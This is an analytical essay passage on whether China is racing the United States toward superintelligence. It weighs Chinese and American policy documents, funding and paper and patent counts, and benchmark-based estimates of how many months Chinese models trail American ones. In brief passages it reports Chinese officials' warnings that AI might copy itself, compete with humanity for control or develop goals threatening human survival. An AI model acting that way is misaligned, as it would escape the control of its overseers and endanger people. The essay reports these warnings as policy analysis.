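Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Robert Work, had both warned about China's progress in AI in 2017. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade. It urged Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress never came close to that figure, but in 2022 it approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, another of the commission's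 priorities.

In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025 and aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute highlights that phrase in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on Chinese technology policy. Most of the plan covers how to reach that goal through fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It includes some research on understanding and controlling AI models, but no state programme to build superintelligence.

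In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The commission can only advise Congress, and the U.S. AI Action Plan, published eight months later, did not adopt the idea.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order mostly shows how loosely a government can use the term, rather than a sudden decision by Washington to pursue superintelligence. Word counts from Chinese plans call for the same caution.

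### Chinese plans and the money behind them

Chinese ministries began to carry out the 2017 plan within months. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the industry ministry's practical targets for 2018 to 2020. Face recognition systems were to detect at least 97 percent of faces in complex moving scenes, and translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85 percent accurate. The ministry also set goals for drones, medical imaging, chips and the noise level of pressure sensors, but none for AI that could do everything a person can.

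In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the roughly two dozen top leaders of the Communist Party. He called AI a strategic technology and wanted China to be among the leaders in AI theory and to control the key technologies. He also compared AI to the lead goose of a flock because he expected it to pull other industries along.

In its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the State Council aimed for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, which may make it sound more ambitious than it is. A penetration rate measures how widely people and firms use a technology, so China could reach a high one largely through AI phones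 and office assistants, without having the world's best model.

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that such plans set priorities that guide other government policies. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from 6 in the 2021 plan. In Euclera's translation, the planners propose to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" and list many uses, including balancing power grids, breeding crops, tutoring pupils, diagnosing patients in small clinics and supervising markets. They also want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would suit a country that hoped to train much larger models. The plan also promotes other fields, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces, and Business Standard's *Beyond AI* concludes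 that China is not competing over a single product.

Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also gives priority to the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous vehicles and networked information. This is strong evidence that China seeks military advantage from AI, but weaker evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence, since drones and targeting software that fall far short of superintelligence can still be very useful to an army.

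*La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026) reports that China's main state chip fund raised $20 billion from 2014, $29.5 billion from 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, and that Beijing created a separate $8.2 billion AI fund in early 2025. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. These totals don't include other forms of state support. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when officials compare bids. He adds that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

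This spending is consistent with a government that wants to use AI in its factories and stop depending on American suppliers. It does not rule out a goal of building superintelligence, because that would also begin with chips, power and data centres.

### Rules that cost Chinese companies time

China has also imposed rules that slow its companies down. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to keep the services' output in line with "core socialist values". If a service can influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard of February 2024 calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing their models' output. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. American companies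 needed no comparable federal approval.

The Chinese government held back the country's best-known chatbot while ChatGPT was gaining users worldwide, because it cared more about political control than speed. But the 2023 rules cover only services for the public. A company can train a larger model and use it internally without registering it, so the rules delay products much more than they delay capability.

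The new five-year plan extends this approach. The planners promise to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment, and to manage AI risks throughout a system's life. They also favour what they call trigger-based regulation in some new industries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the forum that this means letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly once a concrete risk appears. This works when a chatbot insults the Party, but it would work badly for a danger that nobody notices until it is too late to step in.

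### The case that China is racing to superintelligence

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that China's 2017 plan announced an intention to build AGI. Its researchers checked this against Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a "significant body" dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI, and CSET concluded that the aim was genuine. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* neither dismisses AGI or superintelligence as an outcome nor considers it especially probable. The Chinese papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists want to build general AI, but they don't show that the government has ordered a race, any more than American papers would.

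Company statements attracted more attention. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech in Hangzhou under a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". He called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised in February to spend 380 billion yuan (more than $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. According to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, the speech drove up Alibaba's share price and signalled a shift in China's approach to AI.

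The speech shows that the head of one of China's largest technology companies was willing to name superintelligence as a goal, but it is hard to infer much more. Alibaba made the $53 billion pledge seven months before the speech, and the money also pays for the ordinary cloud services that the company sells. Wu was addressing customers and investors, who rewarded him at once. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who has had much less interest in pleasing stock market investors, has also said publicly that he hopes to create AGI.

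The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, describes a "new national system" in which the government builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. It argues that contrasting practical officials with ambitious companies is naive because they are parts of one effort, and that Wu's speech reflects a belief in the Party that general intelligence is attainable and necessary. The description of the system is convincing, but the conclusion about the Party's beliefs doesn't follow, because Beijing can encourage a company without sharing all its chief executive's goals. Sun, who studied the same subsidies, found that the state shapes incentives but does not direct firms to build particular models.

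### The case that it is not

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that Beijing puts practical applications ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Official Chinese references to general AI are rare. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, searched major policy texts for the Chinese term, and Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, searched the documents of March 2026.

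| Date | Document or meeting | What officials said about general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | One mention, in a line about mathematical models and theories |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Officials should value its development and guard against its risks |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Nothing in Xi's published remarks |
| August 2025 | AI Plus initiative | No direct mention |
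| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | One mention: China will explore pathways towards it |
| March 2026 | Government Work Report, which sets the year's tasks | Nothing |

The 2017 plan uses the same Chinese term for AGI as the 2026 line, so Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* isn't quite right to call the later line the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium argues more persuasively that by promising only to "explore" paths, the planners may be avoiding a commitment to the American method of building ever larger models, or to a concept that experts still dispute. Costigan also notes that general AI is in the five-year plan but not in the one-year tasks, so officials seem to regard it as a worthwhile but distant aim.

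She also points out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose AI", while American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. An English headline such as *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* can therefore make the line sound bolder than it is. But Chinese scientists also use the term for AGI in the American sense, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the planners meant that or something more modest.

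Budgets and institutions are better evidence of a government's aims than the words it uses. No public document describes a national laboratory, a deadline or a separate budget for superintelligence. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests he was not mobilising the country for a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people with American ties have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

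China's stated aims may partly reflect its limited access to chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the forum that the five-year plan's push to use existing data centres more efficiently is a response to American limits on chip sales. If a chip shortage also explains why China prefers applications to giant models, its aims could change as its own chips improve. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because officials were already setting targets for translation and face recognition in 2017, years before the strictest controls. China's ageing population and weak domestic demand also give it reasons to want robots and higher productivity, whatever happens with frontier models. But the shortage probably explains some of China's restraint, and to that extent the documents reflect its constraints rather than its preferences.

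The first premise holds as an objection to a general pause, since Alibaba and DeepSeek are building frontier models openly and with state encouragement. It is weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence, because the evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing it but not that the government is. This is only partly reassuring, since a company could reach superintelligence without an order from Beijing, much as American companies are trying to do without one from Washington.

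### Chinese language in 2026

Chinese experts were worried about superintelligence well before 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces such concerns among leading scientists to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about a general AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. By 2025 the cyberspace administration, a regulator, had warned in its AI safety framework that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). VandeHei is therefore wrong to suggest that officials in Beijing don't worry about rogue AI, though he is right that they worry more about threats to their own rule.

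In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of global technological competition and listed six threats from it. According to World Journal's summary, *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, the first was political rumours and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberattacks, spying, foreign monopolies, weak regulation and changes in warfare. The list did not include the loss of human control. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a new danger to cybersecurity. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took Chen's article as a sign that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest with foreign powers rather than a shared task.

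The tone was different two months later, in November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, however, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence burst", which would make the passage less dramatic.

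Company leaders have begun to talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea very plain. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why they pursue self-improving models without much alarm. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offers another explanation in Mint, that people at American laboratories work with more advanced models and so may see more dangerous things.

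The statements of 2026 show that some powerful people in China are pursuing general AI and others fear it, which makes it harder to argue that such people regard it as an American fantasy. None of the statements commits the Chinese government to building superintelligence first. Some sceptics remain, including Jiang Yuhao, who argued in a Chinese policy journal that AI has yet to raise productivity much outside the technology industry.

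### What plans leave out

Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, called the five-year plan long on aspirations and short on specifics. The same is true of many American strategies. Schmidt's commission asked for $32 billion and did not get the full amount. Such plans show what officials thought it useful to promise, and sometimes which ministry prevailed in a policy dispute.

A secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. A superintelligence programme would be harder to hide in some ways, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers whose absence other researchers would notice. But China may not need its own programme, because the government could let Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu do the work and take control if one of them came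 close to superintelligence. The lack of a state programme today is therefore weak evidence of what either Beijing or Washington would do at that point.

Each government's aims can also change in response to its rival. Rendall and colleagues fear that China, though not obviously racing now, may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. There are already small signs of this. After China promised "extraordinary measures" in its five-year plan to become less dependent on foreign technology, a writer in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, defended the phrase by citing American chip subsidies and "Project Genesis", an American government programme to speed up science with AI. In 2017, Schmidt had similarly cited China's AI plan to ask for American funding.

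American wording can therefore affect whether the first premise stays false for superintelligence. Jiang treated Trump's order to rename AI "Super Intelligence" as a relabeling that solves none of the technology's economic problems. A Chinese security official who wanted a larger budget could just as easily present the order as a statement of American intentions.

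## Counts of papers, patents, researchers and investment

The overtaking argument also requires China to be close behind, whatever Beijing's aims are. Before there were general-purpose models to test, people judged this mostly by counting papers, patents, researchers and money, and some of the alarm of 2017 drew on such figures. China already led in several of the best-known counts, but American companies built the strongest models of the following years. It is therefore now possible to see which of the old figures correctly indicated which country would lead.

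### Papers

An early and much-quoted count came from the White House in October 2016, nine months before China published its AI plan. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council used the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, to count each nation's journal articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network". Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. The number of articles had risen sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and the United States no longer produced the most. It also did not lead among articles cited at least once.

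The officials didn't name the new leader in their text, but the chart showed that it was China. The World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016) called China the world leader in deep learning research. The South China Morning Post's *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research* covered only the number of papers published each year, which is all the chart supports. The search counted a paper on a new training method the same as one on a routine application of an old method. One citation is easy to get, since authors can cite themselves. Machine-learning researchers also often publish their best work at conferences instead of in journals. Many Chinese universities paid bonuses for papers in indexed journals, so their staff had a reason to publish more even if they had no more to report.

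The fullest current count is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its staff take English-language publications from OpenAlex, an open catalogue, and use software to identify those about AI from their titles and abstracts. A paper counts once for each country where at least one of its authors works, so a paper with nine authors in Beijing and one in Boston counts once for China and once for the United States. The report also covers patents and "notable" models, and the leading country varies by measure.

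| Measure | Year | United States | China | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI publications | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | China, 2.4 to 1 |
| Share of citations | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | China, 1.6 to 1 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 | United States, 1.1 to 1 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | China, 6.2 to 1 |
| Share of later citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | United States, 1.7 to 1 |
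| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | United States, 1.7 to 1 |

Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers, using the first two rows, gives about 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China. The average American paper therefore drew roughly 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. China leads in total citations because it publishes many more papers.

That sum is less reliable than it looks because 39 percent of the papers have no known country. The unknown share jumped in 2024, probably because the catalogue's records changed. In the same year, the American share of papers fell by 3 percentage points while the American share of citations barely changed. If American papers are more likely than Chinese ones to lack a country in the records, the United States publishes more than the table shows and its advantage in citations per paper is smaller. Leaving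 out papers in Chinese, however, makes China's output look smaller than it is.

The number of AI papers a country published was a poor predictor of whether it would build the best models. China was already ahead by 2018, when a Tsinghua University report, covered in China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding*, credited it with 369,588 AI papers between 1997 and 2017, against 327,034 for the United States. India now also publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States, but it is not widely expected to overtake American laboratories soon.

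Counts of highly cited papers were a better guide to each country's standing in AI models. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 papers and China 33, which fits the American lead in models over the next few years. By 2024 the gap had nearly closed, and over the same period Chinese models became much more competitive. But this measure also increasingly misses the work of frontier companies, which cannot be cited for methods they keep secret. Industry's contribution to the top 100 fell from 17 papers in 2021 to 6 in 2024, although companies alone released 87 of the notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not among the 15 top contributors that Stanford HAI charts.

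### Patents and notable models

Inventors patent what they think is worth protecting, often in products rather than basic research. China's share of the world's AI patents rose from under 20 percent about a decade ago to 74 percent in 2024, while the American share fell from a peak of 43 percent in 2015. Patents aren't equivalent across countries, because patent offices apply different standards and Chinese local governments long subsidised applications. South Korea leads both countries per person, with 14 AI patents for every 100,000 people, compared with 7 in China and about 5 in the United States.

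Counting citations by later patents is meant to correct for differences in patent quality. Stanford HAI expects 44 percent of Chinese AI patents to remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19 percent of American ones. However, this correction favours the United States. Inventors and examiners mostly cite patents from their own country, and American filings often cite Chinese patents while Chinese filings seldom cite American ones, which suggests that citing habits differ. The Chinese surge in patenting also came late, so American patents are older on average and have had longer to collect citations. The American lead in citations is probably real but smaller than 52 to 30.

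Patent counts did not predict which countries would build frontier models. South Korea had the most AI patents per person in the world but produced only five notable models in 2025. A language model's performance depends largely on the scale of its training and on many engineering choices that companies prefer to keep secret rather than disclose in a patent.

The count of notable models is more directly relevant to the overtaking argument. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand if they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A model is assigned to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. The list is not exhaustive, and a group working in English may miss some Chinese models. The count also gives every listed model equal weight, regardless of performance. In 2025 Alibaba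 had 11 notable models and Anthropic had 7, but Stanford HAI ranked an Anthropic model first in its performance comparison in March 2026. Because the list already describes who has been building important models, its agreement with later results is less impressive than it would be for a count of inputs.

### Researchers

In 2018, counts of people gave a more accurate picture than counts of papers. Axios (2018) reported that the Tsinghua researchers also found nearly 14 percent of the world's AI talent in the United States and just under 9 percent in China. China had only about a fifth as many of the best researchers as the United States. WITA's *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (2019) ranked China second in the world for AI talent but found that it struggled to keep its elite researchers. They preferred American and other foreign institutions, where they could work with leaders in their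 field and worry less about intellectual independence, air quality or their children's schools.

In the other tables, a researcher who grew up and studied in Shanghai and now works at Google adds to the American count of papers, not the Chinese one. Chinese universities can train a large part of the field while American companies get most of the benefit. The American advantage can disappear quickly if those researchers return to China or others stop leaving.

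The newest figures on AI researchers exclude China. Stanford HAI takes them from Zeki, a data company that identifies people through visible work such as papers, datasets and models. Zeki found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) states that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far", which may be true but can't be established from a dataset without China. The national totals also don't show where people trained, because they record only where people work now.

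Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The underlying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so part of the drop may come from more people leaving. This net flow, a 12-month rolling average, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was still positive, at 26.0, in 2025. Even the peak was small compared with the 220,520 AI researchers and developers already in the country. A lasting drop would hurt American laboratories over many years, but the drop so far can't have had much effect on who builds the best models in 2026.

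### Start-up funding in 2017

The most widely quoted figures of the period came from CB Insights, a New York firm that tracks start-ups. It calculated that Chinese companies received 48 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017 and American companies 38 percent, the first time China had received a larger share than the United States. MIT Technology Review's *China’s AI startups scored more funding than America’s last year* treated the result as a sign that China was "all-in on AI".

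Other firms counted the same year and got quite different totals.

| Who counted | World total for 2017 | Chinese share | American share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB Insights | $15.2 billion | 48% | 38% |
| ABI Research | $10.7 billion | 46% | 41% |
| Tsinghua University | $39.5 billion | 70% | not given |

The spread comes partly from disagreement about what counts as an AI start-up. ByteDance, which made a popular news app and the video app Douyin, used AI to choose what each person saw. Fortune (2018) reported that CB Insights included it in a list of the 100 most promising AI start-ups, where it had the most funding, at $3.1 billion. An analyst with a stricter definition could have classed it as a media company. The same list could support a claim that China led, because ByteDance had raised the most money, or that the United States led by a wide margin, because 76 of the companies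 were American.

Large deals explain most of China's share of AI venture investment in 2017. ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018) counted $4.9 billion from 19 investments in China and $4.4 billion from 155 in the United States. The average deal was about $258 million in China and $28 million in the United States. *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* (Peng, 2018) lists the biggest rounds in computer vision, including $460 million for Face++ and $410 million for SenseTime. Subtracting those two rounds from ABI's total leaves China with about $4.0 billion, less than the United States.

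China's lead in AI start-up funding lasted a year. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*, CB Insights put China's share at 21 percent in 2018 and 11 percent in 2019, while the American share rose to 60 and then 64 percent. ABI Research's *China’s AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) also put the United States back in first place in 2018. China's share of the number of deals grew from 4 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2019, so Chinese investors were backing more companies with smaller sums. Chris Lai, a partner at a Beijing investment firm, told the South China Morning Post that investors had sensed a bubble and that most of the AI applications they saw went into surveillance cameras.

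CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found the same pattern when it counted large private companies as well as start-ups. In Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, CSET researcher Zachary Arnold described a Chinese boom from 2015 to 2017 and a sharp fall afterwards. He put disclosed investment in 2019 at $25.2 billion in the United States and $5.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure is nearly twice what CB Insights' percentages imply for that year. Adding his estimates for the many undisclosed deals raised the totals to $47.5 billion and $7.2 billion. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* found little evidence that China was narrowing the overall gap.

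So the 48 percent figure was a misleading guide to which country would lead and which kind of AI would matter. Much of the money went to companies that made facial recognition software for police cameras and payment systems. Face++, SenseTime and CloudWalk, which raised $375 million, are all missing from Stanford HAI's chart of the organisations with the most notable models in 2025. ByteDance appears on it with three models. Investors in 2017 were betting on products that companies could sell soon, and few had large language models in mind.

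### Ding's index

In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, tried to combine such counts into one number. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) identified hardware, data, research and the commercial industry as the four drivers of AI development. For each driver, Ding chose measurable proxies and calculated each country's share of the world total. On the resulting AI Potential Index, which runs from 0 to 100, the United States scored 33 and China 17.

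China trailed in every driver except data, where its huge population of internet users gave it an advantage. Ding tested the popular argument that data would outweigh the other three drivers, and found that it would have to matter more than four times as much as each of them for the two countries to draw level. If the score is a plain average, a 16-point gap means that the American leads in the other three drivers exceeded China's lead in data by 64 points in total. Together with the fourfold finding, this implies that China's lead in data was at most about 21 points.

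Ding called the index a first cut and said the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers. Averaging the drivers is a more serious problem, because it lets plentiful data make up for missing chips, when a laboratory that can't get chips can't train on its data at all. The data that language models later needed was also mostly public internet text, which companies in both countries could collect, rather than the records of Chinese shoppers and phone users.

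Despite those weaknesses, the index proved more accurate than the headlines of its time. The United States built the strongest models, and China became the clear second. But the index couldn't measure China's lag in time. A country with "half the capability" might be six months or six years behind, and the case for or against slowing AI development depends on the length of that lag.

### Estimates of Chinese government spending

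Claims about Chinese government spending on AI were less well supported than claims about start-ups. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't explain her method or say that the money was for research or came from the state, but commentators soon treated it as public research spending. One opinion article compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020.

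*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) uses Chinese budget documents to estimate how much the government spent on AI research and development in 2018. It starts from the finance ministry's R&D totals for that year and estimates what fraction of each went to AI.

| Type of research | Total, billion yuan | AI fraction | AI spending, billion yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
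| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The fraction for basic research came from grants by the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A search of grant titles and abstracts for AI terms found 1,268 projects, worth 3.1 percent of the money, and the foundation's own accounts gave between 1.2 and 3.2 percent. For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read 40 government calls for proposals describing 594 projects. They counted 22 as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a broader one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. The military estimate is the weakest because China doesn't publish its defence research budget. They assumed that any science money the ministry hadn't explained might be military, that about 60 percent of it was research, and that the armed forces favoured AI about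 as much as civilian agencies did.

Total Chinese spending comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence that the total was "a few billion dollars" and were more confident that it was not tens of billions. They judged Chinese spending to be of the same order of magnitude as planned American spending for 2020, which was nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and $4 billion for the Pentagon.

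They converted yuan at the market rate of 6.9 to the dollar, which makes Chinese research look smaller than it was, because salaries and buildings cost less in China. At a purchasing-power rate of roughly 4.2, the top of their range would be nearly $14 billion. That is an upper limit, because imported chips cost about the same everywhere, and it is still far below $70 billion.

Another source of exaggeration is the guidance fund, in which officials put in some public money and invite companies and private investors to add more. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund of this kind in 2017. Acharya and Arnold identified 48 funds that might invest in AI, with announced targets totaling $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they announced, which reduces the total to $209 billion. The fastest-investing fund with good documentation invested about a fifth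 of its capital each year, which leaves $40 billion a year. The funds also covered many other technologies, and even on generous assumptions only $2 billion to $8 billion would have gone to AI businesses in 2018, most of it not for research. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, also found it unclear how much of the money in Chinese announcements was being spent, or on what.

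The CSET estimate was a needed correction, but public research budgets mattered less than either side of that dispute assumed. Companies rather than government laboratories built nearly all the strongest models in both countries.

### Private money, state funds and data centres now

The United States and China are no longer close in private AI investment. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 totals at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Large deals now distort the American figure, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. Total venture capital in China remains below its 2021 peak, but Tng and George (2026) find in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* that AI's share of it is growing.

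Quartz notes Stanford HAI's own warning that the Chinese figure significantly understates China's spending because it omits the guidance funds. Economists estimate that such funds provided $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year. The recent rate is surely higher, but adding even three times that average would bring China's total for 2025 to only about $35 billion, an eighth of the American total.

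In its 2025 report *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, Recorded Future judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments combined. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Chinese and American public funding aren't strictly comparable, because a Chinese guidance fund buys a stake in a company while an American agency pays for research or a service. Still, these estimates support the view that Beijing spends more public money on AI than Washington does, as one would expect given that private investors spend so much less in China.

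Figures for venture capital and state funds exclude what large listed companies spend from their own revenue, which pays for many of their data centres. Alibaba, China's most prolific maker of notable models, has pledged $53 billion over three years. That is almost $18 billion a year, more than all the private investment recorded for China in 2025. Some of the money is for ordinary cloud computing, but a measure of Chinese AI spending that omits Alibaba is seriously incomplete. The American figure is incomplete too, since Google also funds its models largely from its own profits.

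Announced investments should be discounted, as Acharya and Arnold discounted the targets of the guidance funds. Stanford HAI records two large announcements from 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners launched Stargate, which plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, and China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The upper figure for Stargate is five times the lower one, so it is better evidence of ambition than of construction. If the Chinese fund raised only a third of its target, as the funds of 2018 did, and spent it over ten years, it would provide less than $5 billion a year for AI and the other technologies combined.

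The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Counting data centres avoids the problem of unspent money, but the total includes ordinary computing as well as AI, and a small server hall counts as much as a campus full of AI chips. Price differences also make spending hard to compare. Cheap construction and subsidised electricity let a Chinese company build more for each dollar, but they don't make advanced chips cheaper, and export controls limit which ones it can buy.

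Since 2018, private investment has correctly indicated which country leads in AI, unlike counts of papers or patents, but it is a poor measure of the size of the lead. American companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, yet in May 2026 Anthropic, which had an incentive to emphasize its advantage over China, put the American lead at "at least several months". The two measures differ partly because the Chinese investment figure is very incomplete, and partly because a leader pays for experiments that fail, while a follower can see which ones worked.

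## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why

The time Chinese companies take to match what American models can do is a better measure of the American lead than investment. Researchers call this the lag and usually give it in months. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. They differ largely because researchers test different skills and compare different groups of models.

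### From test scores to months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail almost every task in a hard one and later models solve almost all of them, and in either case the scores are too similar to show which model is better. To follow progress over several years, researchers merge many benchmarks into one scale.

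CAISI (2026) describes one way to do this. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It borrowed a method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

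Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index and uses it to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. For each day, it finds the most recent date when the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period was American. The longest lag came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

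Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, shows how the method works. It scored 145.3, more than a point below OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.8. With Qwen3-Max as China's best model, the lag on 16 December 2025 was therefore eight months. But Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and a score at the top of that range would have counted as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the highest scorer, so the three-year average is much more reliable than the figure for any one day.

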